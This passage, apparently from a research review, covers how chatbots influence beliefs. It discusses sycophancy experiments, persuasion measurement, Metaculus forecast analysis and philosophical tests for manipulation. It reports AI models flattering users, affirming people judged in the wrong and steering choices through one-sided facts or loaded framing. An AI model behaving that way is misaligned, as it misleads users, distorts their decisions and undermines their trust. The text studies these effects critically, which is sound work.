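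However, if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fitted the person's guess, it would have given that example whichever rule was true, so the person has learned nothing. A sequence drawn at random from the real rule would have disproved the guess 99.2% of the time. Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, a population of rational users with such a chatbot gets no closer to the true rule. The same share of users favours each rule as before, so their views neither converge nor shift, but each user grows surer of their own. A survey would miss this effect unless it asked about confidence.

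The researchers tested this with 557 people. GPT-5.1 gave each person two more sequences, and after each one the person stated a rule and how likely it was to be right. The table compares four versions of the chatbot.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
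| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary model did about as badly as the one researchers told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version, told to praise people enthusiastically, had a success rate of 11.8%, so removing flattery from a chatbot's tone would not necessarily solve the problem. More people dropped out of the random group than from the other groups, but too few to explain its advantage.

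Contradiction helped less than random examples did, possibly because a sequence chosen only to disprove one guess can suggest another wrong one. For example, 2-8-14 disproves the guess "rising by two" but still rises in equal steps. A chatbot that always plays devil's advocate is therefore not the same as an independent source of evidence.

Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the puzzle is abstract and has low stakes. People also couldn't propose their own sequences and check whether they fitted. In everyday use, people can ask for counterexamples or consult another source. But a person who asks a chatbot for signs that a colleague dislikes them may be misled by the selection of examples even if each one is true, much like someone who receives only sequences that fit their guess.

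Personal disputes are a more realistic test. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of the posts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

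The researchers then measured the effect on users. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in the wrong in one of these disputes and read an AI response that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Those who talked to the supportive version were 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right, on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who talked to the critical one. Both effects were larger for the imagined disputes, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

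People did not seem to recognise the support as bias. They called the supportive model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. They also rated the supportive model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the response came from an AI weakened the effect.

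But in the live experiment, the critical model was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some or even most of the gap could therefore come from the critical model making people feel guilty. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* avoids this problem by comparing a sycophantic model with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides, because agreement and challenge may each have their own effects. The people in the live experiment had also chosen ambiguous conflicts, so some may have been right and had no reason to apologise.

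The supportive model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so that side of the comparison is fairly realistic. If two flatmates each took their side of a quarrel to such a model, both might come away surer of themselves. This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophantic advice did not make people's choices diverge, but their participants made smaller decisions, and their control group talked to nobody. Frantzi and colleagues also found no link between sycophancy and changes of opinion about feminism, but nearly every conversation in their study was sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. The live experiment could add a group who think over their quarrel without a chatbot, which would show how much of the one-point gap comes from support and how much from criticism.

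## How can a model's influence be measured without overstating it?

A model's influence on a person is the difference between what they conclude after using it and what they would have concluded without it. Nobody can observe both conclusions for the same person, so researchers compare groups of people. The measured influence therefore depends as much on what the comparison group does as on what the model does.

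### What to compare a model with

The same chatbot can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes experiments in which people used ChatGPT to look into US crime rates or vaccine safety. They ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. In other experiments, people sometimes learned less from a chatbot than from texts by scientific organisations.

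| What the comparison group does | What the difference tells us |
|---|---|
| Decides without advice | The effect of the advice and of the extra time spent thinking |
| Chats with a model about something else | The effect of the advice, apart from the effect of chatting |
| Reads the same arguments as a fixed text | What conversation adds to the arguments |
| Searches the web | What changes when people switch from search to a chatbot |
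| Talks to a human adviser | Whether a model influences people more than a person does |

*DeliberationBench* (2026) had its control group talk to a chatbot about travel because half of the study's topics concerned how chatbots should deal with people, and just using one could have changed participants' views. In the feminism experiment, Frantzi and colleagues had the control group record their views aloud, to separate the model's effect from the effect of thinking the question through. But the recordings were much shorter than the conversations, so some of the difference between the groups could still come from the conversation group thinking for longer.

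*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models' influence with several alternatives. Models and people argued for policies in text chats, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The models moved people about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and 4.1 points more than elite debaters who had practised against the AI. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over these debaters disappeared. A campaign deciding whether to replace its canvassers needs the 5.9-point figure, because using the 14-point figure would make the gain look more than twice as large.

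The conditions being compared can also differ in ways that researchers didn't intend. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some people watched a 30- to 60-second video of an advocate, while others could talk to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. This is a fair test of the two formats as campaigns might use them, but it can't show that a minute with a chatbot is more persuasive than a minute of video.

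Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but not the conversations they go on to have. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll makes it worse. Researchers who compared rude conversations with polite ones would partly be comparing trolls with therapists. They can still use random assignment to measure the effect of giving people a rude chatbot, whatever people do with it. The same problem affects Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison of heavy users of a writing model with people who had no model.

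### Unusual models and topics

Many experiments use models that behave unlike the ones people ordinarily use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time, and Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to use the most persuasive strategy from earlier research. Such experiments show how a model can influence people, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

Researchers may also pick topics on which people are easy to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether chatbots persuade less when they disclose that they are trying to persuade. The study used 60 policy positions, chosen from a pool of 688 because AI had been highly persuasive on them before. This choice makes sense because a disclosure can't reduce persuasion unless there is some to reduce, but it makes the results weak evidence of how much chatbots persuade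 people in political conversations generally. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. In a whole population, many people would already agree with the chatbot, so it could do little to change their views.

In the conversations that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined, seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. Few of these requests resemble a ten-minute debate with a persuasive model. But Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which even the summaries that chatbots write in answer to simple questions about historical events shifted people's opinions. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of ordinary answers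 separately, without assuming that it is zero or that it matches the effect of a model told to persuade.

### Trends, feelings and first reactions

People's answers change between two surveys even without a model's influence. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth among people who received a chatbot's responses and 0.10 points in the control group. A before-and-after comparison of the chatbot group alone would have attributed the full 0.35 points to the chatbot, although more than a quarter of that change would probably have happened anyway.

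Asking people whether a model has influenced or taught them something is easier than testing them, but less reliable. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot for voters largely agreed that they understood politics better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. Someone who had learned falsehoods might have given the same rating. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a persuader's inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as its accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

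People also rarely judge accurately how far a message moves opinions, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They criticise OpenAI for basing a risk rating of its o1 model mainly on such judgements. These could make a model seem more or less persuasive than it is, since people may praise an argument that leaves them unmoved, or fail to notice one that changes their mind.

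Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot moved opinions on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained after five weeks.

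Repeated conversations might renew a fading effect, but it is hard to test whether small effects add up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of a short article or video could last up to a week, but estimated that a proper test of whether such effects add up would need an unrealistic number of respondents. The lack of evidence that they do is therefore only a weak reason to think they don't.

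### Did forecasters follow the models?

Spiro, whose study of models' shared forecasting errors came up earlier, also looked for influence on people outside an experiment. He took 179 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. For each one, he recorded the crowd's last forecast before 1 November and its first forecast after 1 February 2023. He then calculated two numbers:

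- crowd shift = later crowd forecast − earlier crowd forecast
- model pull = models' forecast − earlier crowd forecast

The two had a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007), so the crowd did tend to move towards the models' answers. But forecasters learn from the news, and a good model and a well-informed crowd should both end up nearer the truth. Spiro therefore added a third number, the outcome pull, which is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) minus the earlier crowd forecast. His regression, which estimates the contribution of each pull while holding the other constant, gave:

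crowd shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × outcome pull + 0.023 × model pull

Suppose the crowd's earlier forecast was 40%, the models' forecast was 70%, and the event happened. The outcome pull is 0.6 and the model pull is 0.3. The equation predicts that the crowd's forecast rises by about 3 percentage points. The outcome contributes 3.7 points, the models contribute 0.7, and the constant subtracts 1.5.

The coefficient for the models is not statistically significant (p = 0.36). If the models had no influence, chance would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero 36% of the time. Someone who looked only at the correlation of 0.20 would have reported an influence that the fuller analysis doesn't support.

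The shift and the pull could also be correlated because both are measured from the same earlier forecast, a weakness similar to the one in Spiro's comparison of models' errors. If the crowd's October forecast happened to be 5 points too low and then recovered, the low starting point would add 5 points to both the shift and the pull, so the two would rise together even if nobody had consulted a model.

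The regression doesn't completely remove this problem, because the outcome pull subtracts the earlier forecast too. Rearranging the equation makes this clearer:

later forecast = −0.015 + 0.916 × earlier forecast + 0.061 × outcome + 0.023 × models' forecast

The earlier forecast's weight, 0.916, is 1 minus the other two weights, so it wasn't estimated separately from the data. Any tendency of unusual forecasts to drift back toward more typical values would have to show up in the weights for the outcome and the models. Spiro could fix this by estimating the earlier forecast's weight separately.

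He also compared the subjects on which models and people tend to be wrong. Bias here means the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, in percentage points.

| Subject | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models' bias | Crowd's bias before | Crowd's bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
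| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The models' biases correlated at 0.87 with the crowd's biases from before ChatGPT and at −0.28 with those from afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people, and that forecasters may later have corrected for them. But each correlation is based on five data points, and the 0.87 drops to 0.55 without technology. The crowd and the models were also judged against the same outcomes, so if unusually few of the 16 technology events happened, both would look too optimistic. The data are compatible with Spiro's explanation but too few to support it.

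### How a study can miss real influence

Spiro's claim that movement towards the truth "fully" explains the crowd's shift is stronger than his data support. The 95% confidence interval for the models' coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073. At the top of that range, the crowd would have moved 7% of the way to the models' forecasts in three months, which would be a substantial effect for a technology that had only just come out.

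A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Spiro puts his study's power at about 23% for a true coefficient of 0.023. That figure assumes a one-sided test, which looks only for movement towards the models, but his p-value comes from a two-sided test, for which the power is about 15%. The study had 80% power to detect a coefficient of 0.063.

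Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would give adequate power to detect an effect of 0.023, but by his own figures it would take roughly 1,300. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, was 0.025 with 179 questions and would have to fall to about 0.0093. Because it falls with the square root of the number of questions, this takes (0.025/0.0093)², or about 7.3, times as many. With 500 questions, the power would be under 50%, even with a one-sided test. It would be better to choose in advance the smallest influence that would matter and plan the study around that, because power calculated from the observed effect only restates the p-value.

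Metaculus was also an unlikely place to find influence. The crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so forecasters had good reason to ignore a model's forecast. The site's crowd forecast is a kind of median, which may not change when a few people follow a model. Suppose nine people forecast 42%, 44%, 46% and so on up to 58%. If the two highest switch to a model's forecast of 80%, the median stays at 50%.

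Forecasters had only two months to start using ChatGPT before the later measurement. In place of ChatGPT, Spiro used the three models whose errors he had compared, none of which existed then. If the original ChatGPT gave different answers, he measured the distance to advice that nobody had received, and random mismatches of this kind tend to push a coefficient towards zero. The later models could also create a false sign of influence, because their training text may have described that winter's events. A crowd that simply followed the news would then appear to be following the models.

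Adjusting for the outcome can also hide influence. The regression can separate the models' influence from movement towards the truth only to the extent that the models' forecasts differ from the outcome. If forecasters accepted a model's advice mainly when it was good, much of its influence would count as movement towards the truth. This may not matter to someone worried about errors spreading, but someone asking whether people think for themselves would want to count accurate influence as well.

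Spiro also found no change in the variance of the crowd's forecasts across questions (p = 0.94). But the forecasters on each question could have become more alike without changing this variance. He would need individual forecasts to test for convergence.

Averages can hide influence in experiments as well. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested a display that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics. On a 100-point scale, people with the display moved an average of 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. But the changes among people with the display had a standard deviation of 22.6 points. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 38% of the group moved at least 10 points towards the goal and 28% at least 10 points away from it. Some of this movement is random, since people seldom give the same answer twice. A group that answered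 twice without talking to the chatbot would show how much. A sycophantic model could produce the same pattern by pushing people in opposite directions.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a switch, in which someone changes sides, from a shift in how strongly they hold a view. A yes-or-no question also misses shifts. Someone who goes from 55% to 90% sure would give the same answer both times, but may act very differently. Researchers also can't assume that behaviour follows opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

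People in a control group may use chatbots at home. Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* reports that it would now be hard to find a comparison group of people who had never used one, and that the researcher Gilbert considers it unethical to deny people a technology in a long trial. If a model has already influenced the control group, directly or through friends, the difference between the groups will understate its effect.

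### From a trial to a population

To estimate how much a slanted model would shift public opinion, researchers have to multiply the effect of one conversation by the share of people who have such a conversation, the share of those conversations that lean the same way, and the share of the effect that lasts. The table uses assumed values for every input to estimate how far a slant would move average support for a policy among all adults by election day.

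| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one slanted conversation, on a 100-point scale | 12.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Adults who discuss the policy with a chatbot | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those conversations slanted towards the same side | 20% | 100% |
| Share of the effect that remains on election day | 15% | 50% |
| **Change in average support** | **0.04 points** | **3.2 points** |

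The low case is 12.9 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15. The 12.9 and the 0.15 come from the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, but using them here assumes that an ordinary slanted answer moves people as much as about 14 minutes with a model told to persuade them. The high case assumes that most conversations happen within weeks of the vote. Neither case accounts for repeated conversations, or for people who pass on what a chatbot told them.

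The two results differ by a factor of about 80, although both use the same measured effect. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general point that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but is rarely that much more persuasive. Better data on what people discuss with chatbots would therefore improve the estimate more than another measurement of a single conversation's effect.

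Multiplying averages also assumes that the inputs are unrelated. Suppose half of all adults would move by 25.8 points and the other half wouldn't move at all, for an average of 12.9. If only the second half discussed politics with a chatbot, the true effect on the population would be zero.

Chen and colleagues' estimate of the cost of winning a vote shows how much a conclusion can depend on such assumptions. They put the cost at $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with video adverts. They assumed that chatbots would keep the full effect from the survey experiment in real campaigns, but that adverts would keep only 1%, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they had asked about adverts. With the experts' median guess of 14%, a vote won by advert would cost about $7, making adverts much cheaper than chatbots.

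They also had trouble getting people to talk to a political chatbot. They advertised $1 for a conversation on Meta's sites, but of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, only 73 wrote at least two messages. A company that slanted a popular assistant wouldn't need to recruit anyone, though. Kalla's eight-week trial of hidden persuasion is more informative about that case, because its effect of 0.034 standard deviations already reflects how often the policy came up in normal chats.

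### A study that would avoid these faults

A better study could recruit people who already want advice and ask them about their own decisions and a set of shared questions. Some of the shared questions should have answers that become known later, so that researchers can tell whether people moved towards the truth. Everyone would first record an answer, their reasons and their confidence. The researchers would then randomly assign them to think alone, search the web, talk to a human adviser or use a current model with no special instructions, all for the same length of time. Two smaller groups would answer low-stakes questions using the same model, slanted by a known amount in opposite directions, and would get a full explanation afterwards. Their results would show how large an effect a slant of that strength has.

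Everyone would answer again immediately, then without help after one month and six months. They would also answer new questions of the same kind, to test whether any change carried over. The researchers would report each group's average shift and standard deviation, and record what people actually did about their own decisions. Judges who didn't know which group an answer came from would score its ideas separately from its wording.

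The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each. That is about 390 for a shift of 0.2, similar to the shifts in the social media experiment with slanted autocomplete, but about 13,600 for Kalla's 0.034. Recording people's opinions beforehand greatly reduces the number needed. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the study needs only 36% as many people (1 − 0.8²), or about 4,900 per group for Kalla's shift. Detecting a 5% fall in the standard deviation, about the size of the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann's figures suggest, would take roughly 3,000 people per group if answers follow a bell curve.

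A field trial could then measure the influence of ordinary use. Tappin points to research on social media in which people gave up a service for a while or kept diaries of how they spent their time. Researchers could pay regular chatbot users to stop for a month and record where they went for advice instead. A short, voluntary break would avoid most of the ethical problem with denying people access for years. Assigning whole workplaces or groups of friends, instead of individuals, would reduce the influence that chatbots still have, through other people, on those who stop. Researchers would compare everyone assigned to stop with everyone assigned to continue, including those who broke the rules, because the people who complied might differ from the rest.

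A month without chatbots can't undo habits that formed over several years, so the field trial would probably miss the slowest effects. If researchers could run only one of these comparisons, the ordinary model against a web search would be the most useful, because many people are already switching from web search to language models.

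## What separates legitimate influence from steering?

Measuring a chatbot's influence doesn't settle whether it was legitimate. Suppose a trial shows that talking to a chatbot moves people's answers by ten points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot may have done an adviser's job by telling them something true and relevant that they hadn't known. But it could have produced the same shift by leaving out half the evidence, and then they would have reason to complain.

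Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report 2026 that experts often distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on honest and rational arguments, so that people genuinely endorse their new beliefs. Manipulation influences people to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Bengio and colleagues call the distinction "contentious" because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

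Steering is a broader term than manipulation. It means moving people towards a conclusion by means other than reasons they can see and assess, whether or not anyone intends it. Philosophers have mostly written about manipulation, usually of one person by another, so their tests need some adapting to fit a language model.

### Four routes to the same decision

Imagine someone who asks a chatbot whether to buy a flat or go on renting. They lean towards buying, but after the conversation they decide to rent. This could happen in at least four ways:

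- Correct fact: the chatbot points out that taxes and fees would cost £9,000, which the user had forgotten.
- One-sided facts: it says that tenants can move easily, pay for no major repairs and lose nothing if prices fall. All of this is true, but it leaves out that rents can rise and that a mortgage eventually ends.
- Warm framing: it gives the main facts on both sides, but describes renting as "keeping your life open" and buying as "tying yourself to a thirty-year debt".
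- Unintended default: it recommends renting to nearly everyone whose situation is unclear. Nobody at the company decided this, and millions of people get the same advice.

The table applies six tests to these cases. A "yes" counts against the influence.

| | Correct fact | One-sided facts | Warm framing | Unintended default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | No | Mostly, since omissions don't show | The words are visible, but their effect may not be | The advice is visible, but the general habit isn't |
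| Does it corrupt the user's reasoning? | No | Yes | Only if the feelings don't suit the facts | Only if the advice ignores the user's situation |
| Is someone trying to lead the user astray? | Usually not | Only if someone chose to omit the rest | Only if someone chose the tone for its effect | No |
| Would the user object if they knew how it worked? | No | Probably | Some users would | Unclear |
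| Does it work against the user's interests? | Not if renting suits them | Not if renting suits them | Not if renting suits them | Not if renting suits them |
| Does it make the user's beliefs less accurate? | No | Often, but not always | Perhaps not | Depends on the user |

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. They define an influence as hidden if people aren't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes this definition.

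By this test, the correct fact is legitimate influence, since the user knows that the fees changed their mind and can check the figure. The test also explains what is wrong with the one-sided answer, because a reader can't see what it omits. But whether that answer fails the test depends on what "easily" means. The user could ask for the arguments in favour of buying and have them within seconds, but would only think to ask if they suspected an omission.

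The warm framing is harder to classify. The user can see the phrase "thirty-year debt" on the screen, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. But they may not notice that the phrase put them off more than the debt itself did.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In an example he borrows from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The guilt trip is obvious, but she still cancels her holiday. In Klenk's own example, an online marketing expert sees more and more adverts for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries hard to ignore the adverts, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

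Defenders of the hidden-influence test can reply that once people see an influence, they can weigh it like any other. If they give in, they have acted on a bad reason, but the decision is still theirs. This describes the daughter fairly but fits the marketing expert less well, because she weighed the adverts, judged them irrelevant and found that they still affected her.

Klenk also points out an odd consequence of the test. If a buyer sees through a salesperson's trick, no manipulation took place, so whether a sales pitch is manipulative depends on how alert the buyer is. He worries that governments would respond by educating the public, which is easier than regulating manipulators.

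Disclosing an influence does not necessarily remove it, so hiddenness can't be the whole problem. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings about bias did not reduce the shift in opinion, and Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation. People can learn from such a label where a text came from, but not what it left out. A more specific notice, such as "this answer gives only the case for renting", might work better because users would know what to ask for next. A useful notice is harder to write for the warm framing, because a user who learns that a phrase is loaded still doesn't know how much of their reluctance it caused.

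Disclosing an adviser's slant is useful even when people can't correct for it, because they can still go to another adviser.

### Corrupted reasoning

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising is supposed to. Taken literally, this means that almost nothing a chatbot does counts as manipulation, since someone who reads three arguments for renting and decides to rent has reasoned. If the idea covers every non-rational influence, it includes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples are graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for a job interview.

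Robert Noggle, who wrote that encyclopedia entry, suggested a more precise version in 1996. In his account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs about his wife and a jealousy that nothing she has done justifies.

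Noggle's account explains the one-sided answer well. The user has learned nothing false, but focuses too much on the drawbacks of buying. The account also explains why the warm framing is hard to judge. Some dread is appropriate if the user is about to borrow more than they can afford, and "thirty-year debt" helps them feel it, but the dread is misplaced if they can comfortably afford the repayments. The same words can be fair to one person and steer another, so nobody can decide the case from the transcript alone.

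Sometimes even full knowledge of a person isn't enough to tell whether an influence distorts their reasoning. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, although both statements are true and equivalent. To say which one distorts the patient's reasoning, we would need to know how frightening a 10% risk of death should be, and Noggle's ideals don't specify that.

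Critics also object that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail seem manipulative even though they don't have to trick anyone. Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure also works by causing a mistake, because it gets people to act against their own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. The objection probably matters less for a chatbot that only answers questions than for a companion app that can send guilt-tripping messages when its user wants to leave.

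Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills held that manipulators offer what they themselves regard as bad reasons, or induce what they regard as faulty states of mind. Others, including Jason Hanna, think the reasons must be objectively bad. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that local house prices have been falling. If a human adviser said this and believed it, Noggle's early account would treat it as an honest mistake. It isn't clear what it would mean for a language model to believe it, or whether that question has an answer.

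### Influence that nobody intended

Intention is a poor guide to whether influence is steering, even in the simplest case. A landlord with an empty flat might mention the £9,000 in fees only because he wants a tenant. The figure is still true, relevant and easy to check, so the user's reasoning hasn't suffered, though the landlord's motive is a good reason to wonder what he left out.

The unintended default raises the opposite problem. If manipulation requires an intention to lead the user astray, then nobody has manipulated these millions of people, whatever the advice does to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an algorithm tests different website designs and keeps those that increase sales or votes. It could easily settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers have responded by dropping the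 requirement of intention or replacing it with a lack of care. Others deny that machines manipulate, or say that they do so in a looser sense.

The requirement may be too strict for people as well. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it, and that they need not be aware of either. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty and seem designed to, although Joan never consciously intends this.

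By Klenk's own definition, someone manipulates if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for it. He first called this carelessness. His later essay *Rethinking Manipulation* drops the word because it suggests laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether the other person ends up seeing any reasons.

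Some of what developers do is indifferent in Klenk's sense. Training on users' ratings, for example, can reward flattery as readily as good reasons. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, another of Klenk's essays, also warns of "unwitting manipulation" by people with no malign intentions. A well-meaning charity that asks a model for a persuasive appeal might send out a guilt trip that none of its staff would have written.

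However, indifference doesn't fully cover the default either, because Klenk's definition still requires someone who aims at a particular result, and the company wanted satisfied users, not more tenants. The definition also includes some harmless cases. A user who asks a chatbot to cheer them up may not care whether it gives them any reasons to feel better. Klenk can accept this, since he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, but then his test doesn't identify which indifferent influences are objectionable.

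A lack of intention does not make the advice less influential. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) argues that people experience a model's output as if it came from an agent with intentions and understanding, even when they know it did not. A user who reads "I'd rent if I were you" may therefore respond as they would to a friend who had thought about their life.

It seems best to use intention to decide whom to blame, and to ask separately whether the influence bypassed the user's judgment. If the chatbot recommends renting out of habit, and would still have done so had the reasons it gives been different, it has steered the user, even if no one is guilty of manipulation. The company may still be at fault for not checking for this.

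### Would the user accept it afterwards?

In 1980 Robert Goodin proposed that manipulation is deceptive and goes against what its target would presumably want. One way to apply the second condition is to explain the influence to the user and see whether they object. Most people would object to the one-sided answer once they saw what it left out. Someone who had asked for the best case for renting would not, which is the right result, because the same text is acceptable when the user has requested it.

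Sarah Buss doubts that people would reject manipulation as consistently as this test assumes. She argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship. Some users would likewise say they enjoy a chatbot's encouraging tone and don't mind if it affects them.

A more serious difficulty is that the user judges the influence after the conversation, with preferences that it may have helped to create. Someone who now cares more about freedom than security will naturally approve of an answer that emphasised freedom. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that people's priorities shifted during a conversation and shifted back by the next task, so they might approve of an influence and object to it soon afterwards. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI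 alignment, argues more generally that human goals are themselves "under-determined and manipulable". This makes a principled line between counsel and manipulation hard to find.

Asking people in advance avoids part of this problem. Before discussing any flat, the user could say whether they want recommendations, encouragement or only facts. They would choose a kind of influence without knowing which way it would push them, so that influence could not have produced their choice.

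### Interests and accuracy

Barnhill's definition of manipulation resembles Noggle's, but adds that the resulting faults are typically not in the person's self-interest. This would matter if the company earned a commission from letting agents. But the user ends up renting in all four cases, so judging only by whether renting suits them leads to the same verdict on all four. If renting is best for them, the one-sided answer did them as much good as the honest one.

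Most philosophers reject that conclusion, since they think it can be wrong to manipulate people even for their own benefit. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons. Manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, and it replaces their choice with that of an outsider who probably knows less about their life. The second reason should persuade even someone who cares only about results. For example, a user may have sent a chatbot three messages without mentioning that their mother lives round the corner and may soon need help. If the chatbot gives its reasons, the user can combine them with what only they know, whereas steering leaves that knowledge out of the decision.

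Steering can still be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say that the friend did the right thing, but that persuading her honestly would have been better.

Accuracy looks like a more objective standard, and it explains why few people object when a model talks someone out of a conspiracy theory, but a bad method can also produce a single accurate result. Suppose, with invented figures, that buying would leave a user £10,000 better off than renting over ten years, and the user initially believes the figure is £50,000. A one-sided answer lowers their estimate to £15,000, which is much closer to the truth, but it would have lowered the estimate in the same way if £50,000 had been correct.

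Moti Gorin's account of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons suggests a better way to use accuracy. Dropping "deliberately" gives a test that doesn't require intention: would the answer have changed if the facts had been different? If the fees had been £900, a chatbot that reported them correctly would have said so, but one that always argues for renting would have given another argument against buying.

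This version works well for the unintended default, which is acceptable if the advice changes when users mention something that should change it. It works less well for the warm framing, because whether it is better to keep one's life open or to own a home is partly a question of values, and there may be no fact for the tone to reflect. Developers face the same difficulty in training. Bengio and colleagues note that training models to be truthful or to promote autonomy requires someone to define those contested concepts, and that training for truth can backfire by rewarding deceptions that are harder to detect.

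### No answer is neutral

A developer can't avoid this problem by making the model neutral, because an answer has to select and order considerations. If ten considerations bear on a decision and an answer has room for three, there are 120 ways to choose them and 720 ways to choose and order them. Some of these answers are plainly unfair, but no single one is the neutral answer. Even a nutrition label, which gives only accurate information, encourages shoppers to think about health instead of taste.

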